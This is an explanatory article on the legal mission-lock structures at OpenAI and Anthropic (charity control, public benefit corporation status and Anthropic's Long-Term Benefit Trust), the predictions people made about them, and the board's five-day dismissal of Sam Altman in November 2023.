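# Corporate Structures Meant to Put Safety Before Profit at OpenAI and Anthropic: Predictions and Record

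## Legal forms used to bind an AI company to a mission

OpenAI and Anthropic are AI developers based in San Francisco. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Both take money from private investors, and both state a purpose other than profit. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before selling shares to the public, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

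A company's stated purpose is not legally binding by itself. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but it had no legal force, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a mission lock, a legal arrangement meant to stop owners or managers from abandoning a company's stated purpose for profit. They used a charity, a public benefit corporation and a purpose trust. These forms differ mainly in whom the people in charge must serve and who can sue them if they don't.

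### What directors of an ordinary corporation owe

Both companies have Delaware charters, so Delaware law governs what their directors owe and to whom. Directors and trustees have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for the people they serve or for a stated purpose. Loyalty means putting those people or that purpose ahead of their own interests, and care means, roughly, finding out the facts before deciding.

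In an ordinary corporation, the directors serve the corporation and its shareholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a shareholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, argued that because most investors hold shares in many companies, Meta's directors should consider the damage Meta does to the rest of the economy. Laster, a judge on Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that firm, rather than as owners of other companies. He gave the example of a factory that switches to a cheaper process that pollutes more. The owners collect all of the extra profit but bear little of the harm from the pollution, which is spread over the surrounding community.

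An AI developer is in a similar position to the factory, which is why founders expected investors to press for speed. Every month of delay costs revenue and may lose customers to a rival, while most of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on people who own no shares. Regulation can correct this for pollution. But according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the company's structure, Anthropic's founders believed that laws and norms did not yet constrain AI companies as they do the makers of other powerful technologies. The founders still wanted investment because they thought a company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. They therefore had to take investors' money and build a counterweight to investors at the same time.

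The best-known test of how far the law forces directors to choose profit is *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 Delaware ruling. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website that ran most of its classified advertisements for free, and eBay held a minority stake. The two men adopted a "poison pill", a device that makes it ruinously expensive for an outsider to increase its stake. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture even after their deaths. The judge refused to uphold the plan. He wrote that pursuing other people's interests "must lead at some point to value for stockholders", and that directors who had chosen a for-profit form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay could not openly adopt a policy of not maximizing the company's economic value.

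The same ruling leaves directors considerable discretion. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges do not second-guess a rational decision that higher wages, a charitable gift or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders. Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because they did not seriously try to prove such a benefit. *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a disagreement among scholars about whether shareholder value is a mandatory goal or only a default that founders can change. In Laster's view, founders can tailor directors' duties through the certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state.

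### Charities

A charity has no shareholders. Its directors must pursue its purpose, and its beneficiaries are the public or the part of the public that purpose covers. The beneficiary of the OpenAI nonprofit (OpenAI, Inc., the charity founded in 2015 that controls the business) is all of humanity, which raises the question of who can represent so broad a class in court.

In most American states, only the attorney general has the power and standing (the right to bring a case) to act against misused charitable funds or directors who breach their duties, according to Carlson and Calder (2021) in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*. Delaware's attorney general has the same role, which the Delaware Courts (2026) called a long-standing responsibility under common law, the law made through judges' decisions, in a dispute over who properly ran a family foundation. In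 Justia's *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, a 1979 Delaware case, the institute conceded the attorney general's authority but disputed a private plaintiff's right to take part at all. Donors who have completed a gift cannot sue at common law to enforce its terms unless they expressly reserved that right, according to the court decision excerpted in CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a law school casebook chapter.

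A charity has the strictest purpose of the three forms, but very few people can enforce it, so much depends on whether one public office is monitoring the charity. A spokesperson for Delaware's attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer, for *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, that the state does not often intervene at this level, and that when it does, the case usually involves a nonprofit hospital. OpenAI deals with two such offices because it is chartered in Delaware and operates in California.

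A charity also cannot sell shares in itself, which is a serious limitation in a business that spends billions on computers. It can, however, own or control a company that sells shares.

### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. It can pay dividends or list on a stock exchange. The rules that follow come from the current Delaware Code statute, *Public Benefit Corporations*.

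To become a PBC, a company names one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. The definition is generous: almost any positive effect on people, communities or the environment will do, and so will a reduction in harm, as long as the gain goes to someone other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Directors must then run the company in a way that balances three interests:

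- the shareholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the certificate.

The statute does not rank or weight the three considerations. A board can lean towards profit or towards the public and still comply, provided it has really considered all three.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form most clearly changes which reasons a board may act on. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above what the advisers to Twitter's directors thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

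Directors also get strong protection when they do so. A balancing decision satisfies a director's fiduciary duties if the director was informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit, so those people have no claim under the statute. Directors are unlikely to owe money damages, because Delaware lets companies excuse them from paying for careless decisions, though not for disloyal or bad-faith ones. Under the PBC rules, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not been disloyal or acted in bad faith, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict over the balance.

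Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they must own 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. OpenAI is still private, and at the $852 billion valuation of its March 2026 funding round, 2% comes to about $17 billion. Anthropic began trading as a $1.5 trillion company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Two percent of that would be $30 billion, but because Anthropic is now listed, plaintiffs need only $2 million worth of stock, about one 750,000th of the company. A wealthy individual or a campaign group could afford that. Plaintiffs who sue on the company's behalf must also meet the usual conditions for such suits, such as having owned stock when the board made the decision.

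Reporting duties are light. At least once every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement of the objectives the board has chosen for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The statute does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, but the certificate of incorporation or bylaws can add either requirement.

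Until 2020, a Delaware PBC needed the votes of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to give up the status. The state's legislature then lowered this to a simple majority, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020). It made the same change for companies becoming PBCs. Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Will Make It Easier* adds that, for conversions by amendment of the certificate, the legislature abolished appraisal rights, which let dissenting shareholders have a court set a price for their shares. Today's statute requires no special vote, so a PBC can become an ordinary corporation by the general procedure for amending its certificate, in which the board proposes the change and a majority of the outstanding voting stock approves it. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, a Nevada corporation,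 has already dropped the status.

On its own, the PBC form permits directors to put safety first but does little to require it. It holds as long as the board and shareholders with a majority of the votes support it, unless the certificate of incorporation adds stronger protections. There is also little experience with the form at large companies. ABC News names the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software firm Veeva Systems among the few publicly traded PBCs, all of them far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

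### Purpose trusts

In an ordinary trust, one person (the trustee) holds property for the benefit of others, who can sue if the trustee misuses it. In a purpose trust, the trustees hold property to achieve a particular goal, and there are no such beneficiaries.

Older English law mostly refused to recognize trusts of this kind unless they were charitable. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* discusses *Re Astor*, in which trustees were to use a fund for aims such as good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers. The court held the trust void, in part because nobody could enforce it. A charitable trust avoids this problem because a public official can enforce it.

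Under Delaware law, a trust for a declared purpose is valid even with no identifiable beneficiary, as long as the purpose is possible to achieve. A person called an enforcer takes the place of the beneficiaries. The current wording comes from the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, dates from August 2025, and applies to trusts regardless of when they were created. The trust document can name the enforcer. If it names none, or none is willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. Someone with an interest in the purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a general interest as a member of the public isn't enough. The document may also give the enforcer, or some other person, the exclusive right to sue.

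Changing a trust's purpose is difficult by default. Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* allows it only in specified ways. One of these, under the 2025 act, requires the written consent or non-objection of every enforcer then serving, unless the trust document provides otherwise.

Some business owners put a whole company in a purpose trust so that the people making decisions do not profit directly from them, which the Oregon State Bar (2025) calls steward-ownership. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns much less. It holds a special class of stock that has no economic rights but lets trustees with no financial stake elect a majority of the directors. Investors own nearly everything else. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement lets the company enforce it, along with groups of stockholders who have held a large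 enough share for long enough. No public official plays the role that an attorney general plays for a charity. The investors whose influence the trust is supposed to offset are among those who can sue the trustees, but they would have to base their case on the trust's purpose, which includes the public's interest as well as profit.

### One decision under each form

Suppose a company has finished a model that would earn $1 billion a month. Its safety staff want six more months of testing, but a rival is about to release a similar model. Waiting would cost the company $6 billion, and it could also lose customers to the rival.

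| Who decides | May they delay? | Who could sue over the delay? | Who could sue over a hasty release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of an ordinary corporation | Yes, if they can rationally expect testing to pay off for shareholders | Any shareholder | Any shareholder, but only for harm to the company |
| Board of a PBC | Yes, even at a lasting cost to shareholders | Shareholders above the ownership threshold | The same shareholders |
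| Board of a charity | Yes, and the purpose may require it | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Board of a PBC with a majority that a purpose trust elects | Yes, as in any PBC | Shareholders above the threshold; enforcers could sue the trustees over their own conduct | The same people |

An ordinary corporate board has more freedom to prioritize safety than its reputation suggests. Its directors can justify six months of testing by recording that a disaster would bring lawsuits, regulators and lost customers, and a shareholder who challenged the testing as irrational would probably lose. But the directors become legally vulnerable, as craigslist's owners were, when the danger falls almost entirely on outsiders, or when they admit that they are giving up $6 billion for humanity's sake and don't expect to recover it.

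Directors of a PBC can safely make that admission, but they would be just as safe if they released the model tomorrow after an informed discussion. Only shareholders can challenge them, and most shareholders bought their stock to make money, so a lawsuit over lost revenue seems more likely than one over missing tests. Anthropic's low threshold for suing makes a lawsuit over missing tests possible, but the plaintiff would have to show that no sensible person could have approved the release.

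For a charity's directors, the $6 billion matters only as money the mission could have used. The mission may still not settle whether to release first, because directors who believe the rival's model is more dangerous than their own can argue in good faith that releasing first is better for humanity. An attorney general would have to second-guess a technical judgment to prove them wrong.

The trustees of a purpose trust like Anthropic's influence the release only through their choice of directors, and do not vote on it themselves. This works well for setting a company's direction over years, but less well for a launch planned for next week. The table does not include people whom the model might injure. They could sue afterwards under ordinary accident and product liability law, but none of these forms gives them a way to hold the company to its mission beforehand.

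### How the two companies combined these forms

OpenAI began as a charity and added a business under it:

- **December 2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, Inc. as a nonprofit.
- **2019:** The nonprofit created a for-profit arm under its control, with a cap on what investors could earn.
- **October 2025:** In a transaction known as the recapitalization, the capped-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, the power to name and remove the business's directors.

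Anthropic was for-profit from the start and added its lock later:

- **2021:** The founders set Anthropic up as a Delaware PBC. Its first certificate gave the public benefit as advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", a wording that Willison (2026) found in state filings and that the company later changed.
- **2023:** Anthropic established the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
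- **June 2026:** Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator. The public version followed on 26 October.
- **19 November 2026:** Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

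## What founders, supporters and sceptics predicted

OpenAI, Anthropic, their funders and their critics all wrote down what they expected of these structures before anyone had tested them. Some of the statements describe legal powers, while others are promises or predictions. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2023 that the board could fire him, he was describing a legal power. He did not say that a firing would last, though many listeners probably assumed it would. OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that gets close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a promise that applies only if such a rival appears. OpenAI's 2019 statement that it expected to create far more value than it would owe investors is a prediction, which could prove wrong even if everyone kept their word.

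### OpenAI as a charity without investors

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its founders reasoned that researchers with no financial obligations could concentrate on doing good, and they hoped to build an institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Donors had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

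That was the first forecast to fail. By March 2019, OpenAI (2019) was saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. In 2022, Altman admitted that the founders had not expected scale to matter so much, a remark quoted in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees opposed a later restructuring. The letter collects many of the founders' dated statements, including Altman's 2017 remark about OpenAI's nonprofit status that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

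Some of OpenAI's founding language has since changed. On the day of the launch, Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the announcement, which called for spreading AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website now lacks the word "safely". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that OpenAI also removed safety from its mission statement in 2024. Anyone who judges OpenAI by its current wording is therefore using an easier standard than its founders set.

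### The OpenAI Charter

In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a one-page set of principles for carrying out its mission. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI would also count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped somebody else to build AGI well.

The best-known line of OpenAI's Charter is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI expected to need a lot of money, and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of broad benefit. When it took on investors a year later, it contractually required them and its employees to accept that its obligations to the Charter came ahead of their returns.

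In the Charter, OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it, because a race late in development might leave too little time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would also decide whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI, so an outsider would have trouble proving that OpenAI had broken the promise.

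OpenAI also wrote, in a principle that conflicts with this one, that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocating for safety would not be enough by itself. A company that believes this can always justify continuing to race.

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of the Charter while he worked at OpenAI, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (May 2024). But Anthropic had still not made the Charter's promise itself by July 2023, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a "rather conspicuous refusal" in *Anthropic Observations*. He argued that rivals most need to cooperate when they don't trust each other. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the promise.

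### A funder who wanted a board seat

The charitable funder Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, and the funder's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. With one other director, he was to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. The funder expected most of the benefit to come from this influence rather than from the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organizations that only studied the risks.

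Open Philanthropy also said how it would judge the bet. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, and whether it was helping OpenAI become a positive force for safety. Few other supporters set themselves a test like this. The funder disclosed close personal ties as well: Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties might make a director better informed, or slower to object. (Christiano later became one of Anthropic's first trustees, and he now sits on the OpenAI nonprofit's board.)

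A month later, Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the low price was the problem. The $30 million grant was about 3% of what donors had pledged to OpenAI. If OpenAI did not need the money, he thought, it must be getting something else, most obviously an endorsement as a safety project. Readers replied that pledges are not cash, and that the grant might be a trial before a larger one. Hoffman answered that if the money did matter, the funder was enlarging an organization that added to the danger.

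He was guessing at motives, and his critics had a point about the pledges. But he recognized that a safety-minded director lends a company credibility whether or not the director changes anything, a drawback the funder had not considered.

### The capped-profit company

Under the profit cap that OpenAI adopted in March 2019, the first investors in its new for-profit arm could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own anything above that. Altman explained the worry behind the cap in 2020, in another remark that the open letter quotes. He said that a company that built AGI might capture nearly all future value, which was "not okay for one group of investors to have".

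When OpenAI announced the change, it expected success to bring in orders of magnitude more than it would owe investors and employees, so that most of the value would go to the public. It also expected to set lower caps for later investors. It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI, and planned to focus exclusively on technology rather than commercial products, but by 2023 it was selling ChatGPT subscriptions.

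OpenAI said that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and that those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. It also said it was "committed—legally and personally" to the mission, however the world changed, but in the previous sentence it said it might update the structure. It had not promised to keep the cap or any other particular safeguard. The open letter quotes the commitment but omits the caveat about the structure, which makes OpenAI's position sound firmer than it was.

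On the day of the announcement, TechCrunch reported that some people feared OpenAI would become like any other AI startup. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human-Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019) suggested calling the arrangement "partial inurement", a joke about the rule that a charity must not enrich its insiders.

Irpan (2020) raises the most precise questions in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, which he says he wrote in March 2019 and lightly edited before publishing. He asks what would prevent more changes like the move from nonprofit to capped profit, how anyone could know that the cap on returns would not rise from 100 times to 1,000 times, and whether directors with a stake could use their wealth to take over the board. These were more other people's fears than his own. He thought that OpenAI needed the money if AGI might be near, and he trusted it to do interesting research.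 Neither he nor Nonprofit Quarterly foresaw pressure from employees who held equity, which mattered a great deal in November 2023.

### What Altman said before the November 2023 crisis

OpenAI made its strongest claims in the nine months before its board dismissed Altman. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, Altman wrote that the cap on returns would give the company less incentive to chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". He also wrote that the nonprofit could "override any for-profit interests", and could even cancel what the company owed its shareholders if safety required it.

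OpenAI gave investors similar warnings in writing. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of the companies in OpenAI's for-profit structure, begins with a notice that the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that the company may never make one. On its web page about its structure, OpenAI advised people to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The current version of that page, *Our structure*, has no such warning and describes stock that rises in value with the business.

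In May 2023 Altman presented the structure to a US Senate subcommittee. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, listed five safeguards:

- a public charity as the principal entity;
- a for-profit subsidiary with profit caps, which the charity fully controlled;
- directors with a fiduciary duty to the mission, whose principal beneficiary was humanity;
- a majority of independent directors, who held no equity;
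- binding limits on profit, with the nonprofit keeping all the remaining value.

He added that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI, and that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no board seat and did not control the company. Nearly all of these points describe legal rights, but Altman introduced them with a prediction that the structure "ensures" that OpenAI stays focused on its mission. According to GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023), the implications of Microsoft's stake came up as an issue at the hearing.

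Altman made a more testable forecast in early June. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*, reported him explaining that once OpenAI developed superintelligence, it would probably make decisions that "public market investors would view very strangely". He was predicting that OpenAI would one day give up money for its mission, and that ordinary shareholders would object.

Two weeks later, an interviewer at a Bloomberg conference asked Altman why people should trust him. "You shouldn't", he replied, according to *Sam Altman*, Fast Company Middle East's collection of quotations from the event. He said he had no special voting shares and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Robison (2023) reported from the same conference that he also owned no equity in OpenAI. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that the board should over time become democratic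 enough to include all of humanity. The magazine's article, published just after the board dismissed Altman, called his return unlikely, but he was back within five days.

### Hopes and doubts about Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was more careful when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. Its one firm prediction was that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust was for extreme events. It might, for instance, make sure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else. Anthropic did not expect it to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

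Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer it as an example for others. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, a provision Anthropic called a "failsafe" in case the design proved faulty. The following month, Morley and colleagues wrote that the same provision protects stockholders against the trustees' actions, and described the whole arrangement as a "modest experiment". Outsiders could not judge how strong the trust was because they did not know how large the supermajority had to be. The Information still called the required supermajority "unspecified" in a profile published when the trust chose one of five directors.

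Some supporters hoped for more than Anthropic had offered. Two months before the announcement, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) reported the hope that a board controlled by people with no financial stake would act as a kind of "kill switch" for dangerous AI. In *Anthropic Observations*, Mowshowitz quoted this and called the trust "a great move", but he doubted whether the trustees would really control the board or the board would really control Anthropic. He wrote that Dario and Daniela Amodei would have two of the five votes and need only one more. Trustees who had to fight to regain control might, he thought, be too slow, since "Safety delayed is often safety denied." He also quoted Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who was "pretty skeptical" of corporate governance because companies' incentives, "including ours", are badly warped.

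After the crisis at OpenAI, investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME reported that Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not. One of his reasons was that even directors elected by the trust owe duties to stockholders, so they probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board had. This was reassuring for investors, but it should have worried anyone who hoped the trust could shut the company down.

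TIME published its predictions about Anthropic after OpenAI's crisis but before the trust had a majority of board seats. It forecast that the trust would get its second seat in July 2024 and its third in November 2024. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who had advised Anthropic on the design, had "great hopes" for it but warned that even the best designs sometimes fail. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, thought the structure was better than OpenAI's but still inadequate for AGI, which he believed only governments could oversee adequately. He expected the real test to come when Anthropic ran short of money, because its directors might then feel obliged to compromise with a big technology company.

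### What people expected of public officials

Many of OpenAI's critics also looked to government, particularly the attorneys general of California and Delaware. After the 2023 crisis, the consumer group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit business now effectively controlled the nonprofit. The request came too late to count as a prediction of the crisis, but it preceded the fight over OpenAI's restructuring.

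OpenAI (2024) predicted that the success of its business would leave the nonprofit well funded and better able to pursue the mission. The signers of the April 2025 letter replied that no amount of money would serve the mission as well as control of a leading AI company. They predicted that the restructuring plan would remove most or all of the safeguards that Altman had described to the Senate, and they asked the two attorneys general to stop it.

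OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025 and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. Some observers still seemed suspicious. 80,000 Hours titled its podcast interview with Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* The Not for Private Gain campaign warned in a follow-up that the directors of a PBC would have no duty to put the mission above investors' interests, even if a nonprofit controlled the company.

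After the attorneys general reached a deal in October 2025, California's Rob Bonta promised that his office would keep a close eye on OpenAI, and Delaware's Kathleen Jennings said hers was "not shy to go into the courtroom", according to the campaign Not for Private Gain. The campaign set its own standard in advance by naming five indicators to watch over the following year.

### Six expectations to check

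The table lists six expectations, drawn from these statements, that later events could confirm or contradict. A safeguard that nobody has used or challenged is untested, so its survival is not evidence that it works.

| Expectation | Where it comes from | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dismissal would stand | Altman's 2023 remark that OpenAI's board could fire him | The board removes a chief executive and keeps to its decision when investors and staff object | Investors or staff force the board to reverse itself |
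| Surplus profit would go to the public | OpenAI's 2019 profit cap | Returns pass the cap and the nonprofit receives the excess | OpenAI loosens or drops the cap without giving the nonprofit something of equal value |
| The nonprofit would keep control of advanced AI | Altman's Senate testimony | The nonprofit can replace the business's directors and decide what happens to AGI | The nonprofit loses those powers, or an investor gains rights over AGI |
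| Public officials would protect the charity | Critics' appeals and the attorneys general's promises | Officials block or improve a harmful deal, then enforce its terms | Officials approve a loss of control or value, or ignore a breach |
| The trust would gain and use a board majority | Anthropic's 2023 announcement | Trustees fill a majority of seats by 2027 and choose directors who affect decisions | Stockholders weaken the trust, or trustees leave seats empty or just approve management's choices |
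| The companies would accept real commercial losses for safety | The Charter, Altman's remark about strange decisions, and Anthropic's announcement | A company delays a product or refuses revenue at a cost that outsiders can identify | A company drops a safety commitment when keeping it becomes expensive |

The first expectation concerns only a board's power to make a dismissal last, whether or not the dismissal is wise. The third depends on what people mean by AGI. If OpenAI never declares that it has built AGI, the nonprofit's special authority over AGI may never take effect, however capable the models become.

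If trustees never visibly intervene, it is hard to tell whether the trust is working. Directors may behave well because they know trustees could remove them, or they may behave as they would have without the trust. Better evidence would be trustees appointing a director whom management had not wanted, or a decision that changed after trustees objected.

The last expectation needs the strictest reading, because safety is often good for business. Anthropic said in 2023 that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict in its day-to-day decisions, and a safer product can attract customers. Most safety work is therefore weak evidence of what either company would sacrifice. Stronger evidence would be a case like the one Israel described, in which a company holds back a finished model for further testing and gives up part of its lead.

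## The board's power to dismiss the chief executive: OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. Five months earlier, he had told an audience that the board could fire him. By the following Wednesday he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has dismissed a chief executive since, so all evidence of how this safeguard works in practice comes from those five days and from the participants' later accounts, many of them given under oath.

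### Who had a vote

The power came from the OpenAI nonprofit's bylaws. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes the version the nonprofit adopted in January 2016. The directors are the nonprofit's only members, and only members can elect or remove a director. They can remove one without a reason, and they need no meeting or advance notice if a majority of them consent in writing. The board can also remove any officer, with or without cause.

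Removing a chief executive by surprise takes two steps under these rules. A board meeting requires at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and a decision without a meeting requires every director's consent. But a majority could first remove Altman and his allies as directors. The remaining directors would then be the whole board and could dismiss him as chief executive at once. The 2016 version of the rules allows at most seven directors, but the board had nine at the start of 2023, so OpenAI had changed at least part of the text by then.

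OpenAI's board had nine members until three left during 2023: the investors Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Nobody replaced them. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* points out that this left an unusually small board for a company reportedly worth $80 billion. Three of the remaining six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. Together, Sutskever and these three outsiders had the four votes needed for a majority, which would have been one too few on the nine-member board.

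*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces selected pages of testimony that Sutskever gave in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". For most of that year, therefore, Altman's critics could not use the board's power to dismiss him. They became able to use it because some directors happened to leave.

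The deciding vote also belonged to an employee, Sutskever. Fortune (2023) reported that no board member could hold a financial interest in OpenAI, but Sutskever confirmed that he still held a stake when he left in 2024. When a lawyer asked whether he had worried about losing his equity that weekend, he said he had not. OpenAI's 2019 rules had allowed a minority of directors to own a stake.

Investors had no vote, and employees could not vote for directors. According to a corporate structure chart that Fortune reviewed, the nonprofit held full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees, Microsoft and venture capital firms. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied computing hardware. The BBC notes that a backer of that size would normally ask for a board seat and get one, but Microsoft had none. On paper, nobody outside the board could stop the four directors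 or replace them afterwards.

### From the dismissal to Altman's return

The board announced its decision at about midday on Friday, San Francisco time. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job. The statement gave no examples. OpenAI named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and said that Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job. According to Fan and Nguyen in a Harvard law journal, Brockman was not part of the meeting at which the other directors removed Altman. Brockman quit the same day, and three senior researchers also resigned. Fortune, citing Axios, reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the dismissal a minute before the public did.

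OpenAI's executives soon told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in even blunter terms, that it would be consistent with the mission. He also described a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he didn't know which company had approached the other first. He opposed the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", but the talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The merger would have resembled the help that OpenAI's Charter promises to a safety-minded rival close to AGI, except that neither company was known to be that close.

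On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati was by then trying to rehire him, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became the second interim chief executive in three days. That day Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

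Pressure on the board peaked on Monday, 20 November, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever apologized on social media and signed the letter too. The Irish Times reported that venture investors were exploring legal action and that Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on Shear to quit. Some OpenAI customers approached its rivals Anthropic and Cohere in case OpenAI collapsed. Nadella said he would support Altman at either OpenAI or Microsoft.

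None of this changed the directors' legal position. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still three of the four remaining directors, so they had a majority without Sutskever. Only sitting directors could elect new ones, so Altman's supporters needed these three to agree before they could install a different board. A person with knowledge of the negotiations told the newspaper that the three were prepared to find out whether employees would really quit.

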